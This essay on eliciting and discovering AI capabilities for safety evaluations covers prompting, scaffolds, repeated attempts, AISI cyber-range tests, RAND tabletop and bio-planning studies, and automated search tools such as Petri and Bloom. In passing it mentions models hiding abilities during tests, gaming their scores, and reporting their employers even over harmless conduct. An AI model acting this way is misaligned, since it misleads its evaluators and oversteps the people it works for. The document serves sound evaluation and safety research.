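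Ordinary users made the best-known prompting discovery. In 2020, soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, they noticed that it did better at arithmetic if they got it to write out the steps. Researchers took about two years to study this properly. In 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, by Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems raised the accuracy of a later version of GPT-3 from about 18% to 79%. Anyone who tested that model without the extra sentence would have badly underrated it.

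Testers no longer need to add a sentence telling the model to reason step by step. METR (2024) counted such reasoning as part of the minimum set-up, and companies now train their models to reason at length before they answer. Testers choose how much reasoning to allow, and more does not always improve performance. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) lists hints that a developer might pass on to evaluators, including one to use a medium reasoning setting because performance breaks down on the high one.

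Tools and scaffolding take more work, because engineers have to build them and then find out why they fail. METR recommends at least a command line that returns its output to the model, and some way to keep track of tasks too long for the model's context window. A command line lets the model try an attack, read the error message and try again, as most human hackers do, rather than only describe the attack. Many early failures turn out to come from the scaffold. For example, the software may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may wait for a human to approve its plan when no human is there.

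### More time and more attempts

Even with working tools, a model may need more time than the testers allow. Testers measure this time in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Extra computing time costs money but takes very little staff time, and it can reveal whether a model recovers from mistakes or just repeats them. METR suggests a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task.

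Running the same test again is the simplest method of all. If a model succeeds on one attempt with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, as long as the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, ten attempts will produce at least one success 18% of the time, and fifty attempts 64% of the time. A tester who tries once will nearly always conclude that the model can't do the task.

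In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to AISI, it finished in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was about 30%, a tester had a 70% chance of seeing it fail in a single run, but a 97% chance of seeing at least one success in ten.

Companies differ widely in how many attempts they give a model. According to a Future of Life Institute comparison of what developers disclosed in 2025, Anthropic reported results from five attempts in one set of virology questions, OpenAI from twelve in hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind from ten to fifty in its cybersecurity tests. An ability that appears in 2% of attempts would have a 10% chance of showing up in five attempts, 22% in twelve and 64% in fifty, so two companies could honestly publish different results for equally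 capable models.

It also matters which measure of success testers publish. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports an average success rate of 59% on a set of attack scenarios. On a set of smaller challenges, it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 at least once. The average is the relevant measure for someone who has to rely on a single attempt, while solving a challenge at least once is enough for an attacker who can keep trying and can recognise a success. A hacker knows at once when a log-in works, but someone with fifty recipes for a chemical would have to test each one, which is slow and may be lethal. Repeated attempts are therefore more worrying in hacking than in most other fields.

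The formula does not hold when attempts are not independent. If the model lacks a permission it needs, it will fail fifty times for the same reason, and the fifty attempts will provide about as much information as one. An earlier attempt can also change a later one. An agent that keeps notes may improve each time, and a real company that notices the first break-in will make the second one harder.

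Averages over several tasks can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts across a hundred tasks. If each task has a 2% success rate, the model will solve about eighteen of them when given ten attempts at each. But if it always solves two tasks and never solves the other ninety-eight, it will solve only two. Testers should apply the formula to one task at a time, and read some of the failures to see whether they have a common cause.

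### Further training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of the task. It requires the most from testers, who need access to the weights or to a training service, a supply of good examples, and people who know how to use them. It can reveal abilities that no prompt brings out. The examples may also teach the model a new ability, which still counts as a capability if the people one is worried about could do the same training, as they can with any model whose weights are public.

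Fine-tuning can fail for ordinary reasons. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that a model might do better with a strategy no human would use than by imitating human examples, and that it might need more examples than the testers have. A model may also conceal an ability during a test, which is another reason not to treat a low score as the limit of what the model can do.

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues made the first serious attempt to quantify all these gains. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reviewed published improvements of several kinds, including prompts, tools and scaffolds, and estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain as each one. Most of the improvements were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold, while fine-tuning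 typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

AISI still cites a range of five to twenty times, but it is a poor guide to any current model. Davidson and colleagues compared results from other people's papers and ran no experiments. Developers have since built much of the gain into their models by training them to reason and use tools, so testers start from a higher baseline. Testers now measure the effect directly on each model. For The Last Ones, AISI plotted the number of steps each model completed against the tokens it had used, up to 100 million. If the line is still rising at the end of the token budget, the testers know they stopped too early, which they could not learn from a general multiplier.

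### What testers should do and what they need to know

This work depends heavily on the skill of individual testers, and both AISI and METR have tried to make it more systematic. AISI's protocol is a checklist that covers designing experiments, sharing results, and building prompts and scaffolds. Researchers set a baseline, decide beforehand how they will analyse the results, and run a small pilot. They record which methods helped and which didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the ones that failed. Before they accept a score, they also look for glaring failures and work through the known prompting techniques. AISI treats the more intuitive parts as habits that are still developing, which seems right for work it calls part science and part craft.

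METR's guidance is more specific about what to do when a model fails. Some failures are "spurious", meaning easy to fix and largely unrelated to ability, such as a refusal or an answer the model submits without checking. Testers may fix these even during the scored run, or count the run as a success. Other failures are "real", such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Testers should try to overcome these on the practice tasks, but they have to accept them in the scored run. Some fixes involve trade-offs, helping with one task but hurting with another. For example, an agent that checks every step will make fewer mistakes but may run out of budget before it finishes.

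At the end, the testers sign a declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one. This is a good test of elicitation because the second team can show that the first missed something.

In 2024, METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. METR's *autonomy evals guide* estimates that a small, experienced team would need up to a month to follow them. It warns that testers will overrate the model if they wrongly treat a real failure as spurious, and underrate it if a fixable weakness never shows up as a distinct failure they can repair. Time was a problem when METR tested OpenAI's o1 later that year. Small changes to the scaffold kept improving the results and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable, so METR could not confidently set an upper limit on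 the model's abilities.

Outside testers lose much of their time rediscovering what the developer already knows. In its example framework, METR lists what a company should give them. Access includes a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning, generous usage limits and any tools they need. The company should also hand over earlier test results and answer a series of questions, including these:

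- Did anyone spend at least one full working week on getting the model to perform complex tasks as an agent?
- Would an outsider with a simple scaffold be likely to match the best performance the company has seen?
- Has any training quietly reduced abilities that matter for risk?
- Does the model have much stronger abilities that appear only with a tool, format or setting the testers have not received?
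- Does the model have known quirks, such as a habit of gaming its score or stopping to ask for confirmation?

The company could answer most of these questions quickly, and a wrong guess about any of them could waste weeks. The question about tools and formats is the most important for discovery, because outsiders who lack the right tool cannot tell that it is missing. The testers depend on the company to answer honestly, so METR suggests that several of the company's researchers check the answers for omissions.

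The EU's Code of Practice now requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match it to the resources of likely attackers. Developers disclosed their elicitation methods unevenly in 2025. The Future of Life Institute found details for the models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none for those of Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers. OpenAI said that it used helpful-only versions and scaffolds where relevant, but did not specify in which tests. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's abilities or the set-up.

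### A hardened network for $168

A test that two OpenAI models passed in late 2026 is the clearest recent example of how a set-up affects a result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated network so far, which it spent five months building with a security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy contained no weak path for the model to find. The model started on a machine with network access but no log-in details, and had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator in the fictional company's research division.

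*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. This was ordinary elicitation, because they wanted to know what the models could do rather than what the public versions would allow. AISI makes clear that someone using the public product would get a different result.

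Other features of the set-up made the task itself easier. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the network had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. A competent team would have plenty of chances to notice an intruder who needs fifteen hours. The testers had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it worked badly inside a simulation. And they had misconfigured a router, so the model could make its connections appear to come from inside the network. The designers had intended the model to break into the outward-facing machines first, but this error let it reach protected systems without doing so.

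With the safeguards off, the result is still a valid lower bound on what the model can do to this network, but the missing defenders and the faulty router changed the network itself. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model can break into a well-built but unmonitored system from a better starting position than an attacker should have. It is much weaker evidence about a company with an alert security team. Only runs with the router repaired could show how much the fault helped. The favourable conditions can't fully explain the result, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

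The result may also understate the models' abilities. According to Zorz, the institute thought that a better scaffold, a larger token budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve performance. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, while the institute had given some runs of earlier models on The Last Ones only 10 million. With that limit on Zero Energy, at least half of the twelve successes would have failed, and the institute might have concluded that its network was secure.

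### A task that nobody chose

Zero Energy surprised its makers, who had expected it to hold for much longer, but hacking was already on everyone's list of dangers. Elicitation is well suited to this kind of surprise but much less useful for finding a danger that nobody listed, because the tester has to start by picking a task. The tester then scores the model on that task, changes the set-up and scores the model again. Without a task, the tester has no score to show whether a change helped.

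Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that a developer who relies on safety tests makes two separate assumptions, that its list of threats is complete and that its elicitation was good enough, and should have to defend each. They think many assumptions of this kind cannot yet be justified. The joint international guidance of 2026 requires testers to define what they are measuring before they start. This is sound advice for measurement, but it excludes everything outside the definition.

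Heavy tuning for one task may even make other abilities harder to see, as METR's trade-offs suggest. A scaffold built for breaking into networks, with hacking tools and instructions to keep going until it has a password, may do badly at reading a contract or winning someone's trust. A red-teamer who uses it to test an unrelated idea might wrongly conclude that the idea doesn't work.

Many improvements help with almost any task. A model that refuses less, has a working command line and browser, remembers what it has done and can run for two days will be better at fraud, research and hacking. The failures METR calls spurious are examples, since by definition a fix for one kind of task also works for nearly all others. Testers who make these fixes also improve the model's performance on tasks nobody has thought of yet. If they then give it a broad goal and a long time to pursue it freely, it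 may do something nobody expected.

Zero Energy partly supports the reply, because a strong general set-up and a long run revealed methods that the testers had not specified. The models received an objective but no instructions on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. They also got in by routes that nobody had planted.

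However, the testers chose the purpose. A model told to recover a password will look for ways to do that, however long it runs. A broader goal leaves more room for unlisted uses. In one form of red teaming at AISI, an expert starts with an aim such as "make a lot of money" and explores how far the model can get. There are many ways to make money, and some of them are crimes that no evaluator has heard of. But someone still has to choose the goal, and AISI notes that this work takes so much human effort that testers usually try each scenario only once. One try will almost always miss an ability that appears in 2% of attempts. AI systems can propose many more tasks than people can, though someone then has to decide which results matter.

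The reply is therefore right about methods but only partly right about uses. Even so, an organisation should pay first for repairs that help with every task, because the red team, the long free runs and the fixed tests all benefit from them. Tuning the set-up to one task can wait until somebody has found a task that justifies the work. At $168 a run, fifty long runs with fifty different goals would cost about $8,400 in computing, far less than the few million dollars that METR allowed in 2024 for a full evaluation of a single type of risk. The expensive part would be paying people to read what the model did, including in the runs that succeeded, since a model can reach an ordinary goal by a method that deserves its own test.

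## Using tabletop games to find uses and responses

Long free runs need goals, and a tabletop game can supply some before anyone pays for computing, because each player wants something and looks for a way to get it with whatever AI the rules provide. Players usually work from a written description of what the AI can do instead of using an actual model.

### A game about late trains

In an invented game, a train operator refunds part of the fare when a train is late, but few passengers bother to claim. Four people play the operator, a passengers' group, a small software company and the regulator. Each gets an aim, a budget, a page describing the situation and a card stating that an AI agent can now fill in any web form correctly for a few pence.

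In the first turn, players write down their moves and hand them to the umpire, so nobody can adjust to the others' moves. The passengers' group and the software company have talked in the corridor and offer to file claims for every passenger automatically. The operator doesn't know this and cuts its claims office to save money.

The umpire then works out the result. The office can process 2,000 claims a week and now receives 9,000, so the backlog grows by 7,000 a week and reaches 28,000 after four. People who claimed by hand also have to wait for their money. In the second turn, the regulator threatens a fine. The operator considers blocking automated claims but decides instead to pay passengers without requiring a claim, since it already knows which trains were late and who had booked seats on them.

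After the game, the players reveal their private moves and explain what they considered and rejected. A player may have dropped an unusual idea only because it didn't suit their role, so organisers should record this discussion as carefully as the game itself.

This game produced a use (claiming for everyone at once), a combination of actors (one with the passengers and one with the software) and a response (paying automatically).

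### An AI race and a robot insurgency

The best-known game about AI is probably Intelligence Rising, in which teams play countries, such as the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, as they race to build more advanced systems. Facilitators reviewed 43 games played over four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements and then struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity was often important, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. These patterns concern how governments and companies might behave. The facilitators who identified them had also ruled on the players' moves, so their own expectations may have influenced the results.

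RAND, an American research organisation, runs a simpler kind of game. In its "Day After" exercises, ten to sixteen people usually play senior US officials who must advise the president on an AI crisis. An exercise lasts two hours, has two turns and requires no preparation. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.)

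*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. In the first turn, players learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading around the world. Of the fifty players across the four runs, seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

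All four groups wanted to know who was responsible, because different culprits would require incompatible responses. If China had attacked, players wanted to deter or pre-empt its next moves, perhaps around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to lock down networks. Every group also wanted a way to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything.

The interest in attribution was partly built into the exercise, since the organisers had withheld the attacker's identity and asked players how to respond to the uncertainty. A more interesting point came up in only one run, when players noticed that their plans depended on talking to companies and foreign governments over networks that the AI had probably already compromised. They concluded that the government would need a separate, trusted way to communicate. Smith and colleagues do not list what they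 expected before the first run, so readers cannot tell whether this surprised them.

RAND has run another scenario more often. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Their advice depended partly on whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. Running more games could not settle that question, because the organisers had written an answer into the scenario.

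RAND's format is much better suited to finding responses than uses. All the players are on the same side, nobody plays the attacker, and the organisers write both turns in advance. The exercises therefore lack the opponent whose unexpected moves Schelling valued. Organisers who want to find uses should give some players a reason to exploit the AI, as the train game did.

### What the umpire supplies

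In the Robot Insurgency scenario, AI agents take over factories because the organisers decided they could, so the players' discussion is not evidence that any AI system can do this. The Naval War College's umpires also had to guess how future aircraft would perform, but the Navy could later check those guesses against real aircraft.

At most, a game like this can show that if a model can do X, someone would use it for Y. Even this is uncertain, because the player isn't risking money, a job or prison. A single game shows only that one person, given a certain aim, saw a reason to do Y.

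In the train game, X is filling in claims accurately and cheaply. To test it, the organisers could build a copy of the operator's website and invent 200 journeys, 80 of them late enough for a refund. They would give an agent the booking emails and train records, and ask it to claim whatever the passengers are owed. Before the test, they would write down the assumptions they made in the game, for example that the agent would file at least 95% of the valid claims correctly, make no more than two invalid ones, and cost less than 50p per claim. They would also give the task to a simple program without AI, because the new model adds little if the program does just as well.

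If the agent files 78 of the 80 claims correctly, makes no invalid ones and costs 30p per claim, the assumption holds, at least on this scale. If it files only 50, the organisers should try a better set-up, then keep the idea on file for the next model. If it files all 80 but costs £12 per claim, and the average refund is £8, the model has the capability but no company would make money from it.

The test can't check the umpire's other assumptions. To find out whether 9,000 claims a week would overwhelm a claims office, the organisers have to ask someone who runs one. They should also ask passengers' groups whether they would want to do this, and find out whether anyone already does.

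### Real models and imaginary attacks

RAND's study of biological attack planning falls between a tabletop game and a live test, because the players had a real model but never carried out their plans. The preliminary report (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023) found that language models could produce concerning text but did not determine whether that text would make any practical difference. The full results are in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024).

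Twelve teams of three researchers played hostile groups in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model (LLM A or LLM B). RAND assigned the teams at random and aimed to give each one a strategist, someone who knew biology and someone who knew language models. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for at most 80 hours.

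Four biology experts and four security experts first scored the plans separately on a nine-point scale. At a two-day meeting, the experts who had given a plan its lowest and highest scores explained why, in that order, and after further discussion everyone scored it again. Each plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). One plan scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its overall score was 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88. The geometric mean penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and hopeless in the other, which makes sense because an attack would need both the biology and the operations to work.

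Plans by teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, and plans by teams with only the internet scored 3.52. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). None of the plans was rated satisfactory.

With twelve plans, the study could have detected only a large effect. The published scores give a rough 95% range for the models' effect, from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The teams also had to work around the models' safeguards. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet, so the scores probably understate the model's knowledge.

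RAND added three specially composed teams to one scenario, all with access to a model. Two had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of fifteen. The third was highly skilled with language models but had no background in biology or operations. It got the highest score, 5.24, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary team in that scenario.

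The chat logs and interviews suggested that this team did well mainly because it read published research carefully, rather than because its members were skilled at getting useful answers from the model. The team had also started late, so only four experts judged its plan, and they did not hold the meeting that lowered the other plans' scores by an average of more than half a point. A similar reduction would have put the team's plan in second place overall. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

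The models date from the summer of 2023, so these results are almost no guide to current models. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, another RAND publication, that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no laboratory experience difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. With mid-2025 models, participants were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone. The models alone often did better still, so the participants were not getting the most out of them.

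Answering questions on a computer is easier than working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, found a gap between the two.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, is the closest successor to RAND's study. The researchers asked people with limited relevant education to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a model from the start and others had only a search engine. One group planned without the model, then used it to revise their plans, so the researchers could distinguish the model's help in writing a plan from its help in improving one. Experts judged the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers confirmed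 a material benefit from the model only for radiological attacks.

One recent trial was less careful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes from a planning trial with only a handful of participants that neither Beam, a new model, nor its rival Kimi K3 gives novices material help with a biological weapon. So small a trial is a weak basis for ruling out such help, and the report also acknowledges a significant outlier among the results.

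In all these planning studies, as in the DEF CON contest, the organisers set the goal beforehand, so players had little reason to mention other harms. Nobody tried the plans, so the judges also did part of an umpire's job.

### Putting a price on an invented disaster

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) ask whether RAND's teams would have found other ways to do massive harm with language models. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. They propose writing detailed stories to keep moving events from the third group into the second, and having other people estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do.

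The idea comes partly from insurance. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. One of its scenarios specified a street corner in Atlanta, a date and an hour. Insurers need such details to work out which of their customers' buildings would be damaged.

For AI, an agency would write one story at a time and send it to a group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers. The underwriters would estimate the chance of the event over a given period and the losses if it happened. They would also update their estimates for events that had actually occurred. The agency would then combine the figures and publish them with the story.

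Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of damaging events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one event. If events happen λ times a year on average and the average loss per event is ξ, the expected loss over t years is λξt.

Suppose the train operator's software fails twice a year and each failure costs £50,000, for an expected loss of £100,000 a year. After the game, underwriters estimate that a flood of automated claims has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost £3 million, which adds £150,000 to the expected annual loss. An estimate based only on past events would have been less than half the total.

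This depends heavily on the 5% estimate. At a chance of 0.1%, the flood would add only £3,000 a year, and nobody has a record of such floods to show which figure is better. Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model, which is weaker evidence than a trial with real underwriters would be. The underwriters also have to guess whether an AI agent can do what the story requires. A live test would help, because they should lower their estimate sharply if the agent can't fill in the form.

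### Vivid stories, familiar plots and difficult umpires

People may leave a game convinced that its events are likely. A detailed story feels more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. If a story needs five things to go wrong, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only a 17% chance. *Dark Speculation* recommends richly detailed stories, which could make this problem worse.

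The proposal's main safeguard is to keep the people who write the stories independent of those who estimate the probabilities. This should help, since writers tend to become attached to their plots, but underwriters can also be persuaded by a good story. A safer method would use the detailed story only to estimate losses, and would estimate the probability of the broader kind of event it illustrates. In the train example, underwriters would judge the chance of any large surge in automated claims, however it began.

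Players may also repeat what they have read. People who work on AI policy know many of the same published scenarios, so a game that ends with a rogue AI or a race with China may reveal little that is new. RAND chose Robot Insurgency partly because people already discussed its dangers regularly. Familiarity is less of a problem when the purpose is to practise a response, since officials can learn a lot from a familiar crisis. To find new uses, organisers should ask players to list beforehand the uses of AI they expect, then look for moves that are not on anyone's list. They should also invite people who don't follow AI, as RAND did to some extent by including officials from outside the field.

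A different group might have played the game quite differently, so it helps to repeat it. A concern that comes up in ten groups is probably not just one person's preoccupation, but all ten may raise it because they were given the same briefing, as with attribution in the Robot Insurgency runs. Organisers who keep only recurring ideas can also lose the most useful ones, such as the need for separate communications, which one group in four thought of. When the aim is discovery, an idea needs to come up only once, provided someone checks it afterwards.

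Umpires are easier to compare than players, because organisers can give two umpires the same written moves and ask for separate rulings. In the train game, one umpire might let 9,000 claims through while the other rules that the operator's website would block the agent on the first day. The organisers would then know to add that block to their copy of the website before testing the agent.

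## Using AI systems to search for capabilities and uses

An AI system can propose and try thousands of tasks for a few cents each, whereas a tabletop game takes a room full of people and may produce only a few ideas worth testing. Most of the AI system's tasks will be dull, and someone still has to find the ones that matter.

### How the search works

Most systems of this kind repeat the same steps:

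1. One model, the proposer, reads a sample of tasks from an archive and writes a new task, with instructions and a way to score the answer.
2. A novelty check compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds too little.
3. The model under test, the subject, attempts the task, usually several times.
4. A judge scores the attempts. A few lines of code can do this if the task has one right answer. Otherwise the judge is another model.
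5. The task and its score go into the archive, where they influence later proposals.

Suppose the archive starts with a single trivial task, repeating a sentence. The proposer then generates the task of finding two clauses in a lease that contradict each other, and the subject succeeds every time. The next task is harder, finding the clause that would let a landlord keep the deposit whatever the tenant does. A few rounds later, the task is to write such a clause so that no tenant will notice it. The search has now reached a use that may not be on anyone's list of dangers. But the archive will record it as a success at legal drafting unless the judge, or a person reading the archive, identifies the clause's purpose.

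Researchers used language models to write tests before anyone automated the whole process. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used models to write 154 sets of test questions. One finding was that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. The researchers chose which behaviours to test and the model wrote the questions, so the method made tests much easier to produce but did little to extend the list of things to test.

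### What Automated Capability Discovery found

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, let the proposer choose the topics too. In their main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o was both proposer and subject, so the model was exploring its own abilities. The proposer wrote each task as a small computer program, checked its own work for mistakes and adjusted the difficulty according to how easily the subject handled it. For the novelty check, software found the most similar tasks in the archive, and the proposer decided whether the new one was "interestingly new".

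After 5,000 rounds, the archive held 1,330 tasks, each costing about ten cents. Software grouped tasks with similar descriptions into 25 clusters, including puzzles, computer code, advanced mathematics, creative writing and the interpretation of legal texts. About a fifth of the proposals still passed the novelty check at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks.

Some results were surprising for a model of that time. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle, a variant the researchers could not find online, but got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong.

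Two of the other published examples are less convincing. In one, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, which Lu and colleagues count as a failure to follow simple instructions. But a case-sensitive program would have given the same answer, because the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", though most people would expect "Cat".

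The other example, presented as a success at spatial reasoning, asks for a description of a solid object from three views. The front view shows a triangle three units high on top of a square four units high, for a total height of seven, but the side view gives a total height of five. GPT-4o called the object a square pyramid and repeated the conflicting measurements. The best answer would have been that the views are inconsistent.

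Lu and colleagues also asked people to check the tasks and scores. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and the automatic judge's scores agreed with theirs fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that people accept with the share of human-accepted answers that the judge passes. If the two shares were equal, people would reject about one in seven of the judge's passes.

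The experiment is good evidence that a model can produce a large and varied set of workable tests with very little human effort. It is much weaker evidence about danger, because the subject answered in text without tools and the proposer searched for interesting tasks rather than harmful ones. The experiment also had no dated list of expected abilities, so nobody can count how many of the 1,330 tasks revealed something unanticipated.

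### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's Petri, a free tool released in October 2025, tests models for troubling behaviour rather than skill. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the model will deceive its employer". An "auditor" model then plays the users and simulates the tools, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model scores the conversation for many kinds of bad behaviour, so it can flag some that the researcher didn't ask about.

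Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. In some conversations, the model tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional organisation it worked for. The researchers then varied the story and found that models sometimes did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. People had already seen models report their employers, but reporting harmless conduct is odd enough to deserve its own test.

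Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, can produce such a test. The researcher describes one behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios that might bring it out, runs them and estimates how often and how strongly the behaviour appears. Bloom therefore suits researchers who have already noticed a behaviour and want to measure it.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a system that develops new models alongside new tasks and adjusts each task based on how difficult the previous one was. This could reveal abilities that appear only after further training, which a search that tests a fixed model would miss.

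### Familiar ideas and generous judges

A proposer learned from human writing, so it may return to the categories that people already use. The best evidence of this comes from Lu and colleagues, who kept GPT-4o as the model under test but replaced it as the proposer with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. The new search produced 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters, including subjects that GPT-4o's own search had missed, such as biology inspired by quantum physics. Because the model under test was the same, GPT-4o had missed these subjects because of the tasks it proposed.

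The proposer also decided which tasks counted as new, so the figures exaggerate the difference if Claude labeled tasks as new more readily. A map of the tasks by similarity is better evidence, and it shows that Claude's tasks covered most of the areas that GPT-4o's did, as well as areas that GPT-4o's did not. When Lu and colleagues repeated the search with GPT-4o as proposer, they got much the same collection each time. This is a sign of reliability, as they say, but it also means that rerunning the same proposer is a poor way to find what it missed.

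Training the proposer helps a little. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. A question-writer trained with rewards for exposing failures covered 126 different skills, compared with 109 for the best alternative. Eleven of those skills, such as detecting damage, appeared in none of the other methods' questions. However, all the questions were still about pictures.

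A cheaper remedy is to give the AI system that proposes tasks material from outside the AI field. An organisation could add court judgments in fraud cases, insurance claims or players' notes from a tabletop game to the starting archive, then count how many of the resulting tasks fall outside its written list of risks. It should also run the search without this material to see whether it made a difference.

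Judges' errors are a bigger problem for surprising results than for ordinary ones. Suppose a search includes 1,000 very hard tasks, of which the subject solves 20 (the numbers are invented). The judge correctly passes 18 of these but also wrongly passes 5% of the 980 failures, which is 49 tasks. Only 18 of the 67 reported successes, or 27%, are real. A judge that is right about most tasks can therefore produce a list of surprising abilities that is mostly wrong.

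Lu and colleagues found that their judge was slightly too generous and agreed least with people on tasks that people considered very difficult. The errors can be larger for dangerous subjects. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics and compared an AI judge with three human experts. On a 100-point scale, the judge scored the models 23.8 points higher than the experts did for resisting a persistent attacker, which made them look safer. It also scored them 18.4 points higher for the harmfulness of the answers they gave, which made them look more dangerous. The judge put the results in roughly the same order as the experts did, so Jin and colleagues sensibly use it only to rank models.

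Adding a second AI judge catches some mistakes, particularly if it comes from another company, but both judges may share a bias. People should therefore read every surprising success before anyone acts on it, and also read a random sample of the failures. In the invented example, that means reading 67 answers, which a specialist could do in a few days.

An automated search also tends to favour tasks that are easy to mark. A program can check whether the subject decoded a message, but not whether a letter would persuade a widow to hand over her savings. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that tasks like the one in which Claude asked GPT-4o to design a language for creatures that navigate by echo were extremely hard to score definitively. Jin and colleagues found that AI judges agreed with each other much less about how harmful an answer was than about whether a model had resisted an attack.

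Nobody seems to have measured how many useful tasks a search loses in this way. An organisation could estimate the number by saving every proposal that the system discarded as unscorable and asking specialists to read a few hundred of them. It could also turn some vague tasks into ones with a visible result. In the train game, for instance, a judge can check whether the copy of the operator's website pays the refund, instead of deciding whether the claim is well written.

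### Nine hundred and fifty agents and an odd stretch of DNA

In the best-known open search of 2026, agents running Anthropic's Claude searched DNA databases and sent written reports to human reviewers instead of having their findings scored automatically. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes the work. Biologists usually search such databases with software that sorts genes by features chosen beforehand. The software overlooks anything odd outside those features, just as a fixed list of dangers misses any danger not on it. An expert reading the raw sequences might notice such oddities, but the databases hold billions of proteins, too many to read through.

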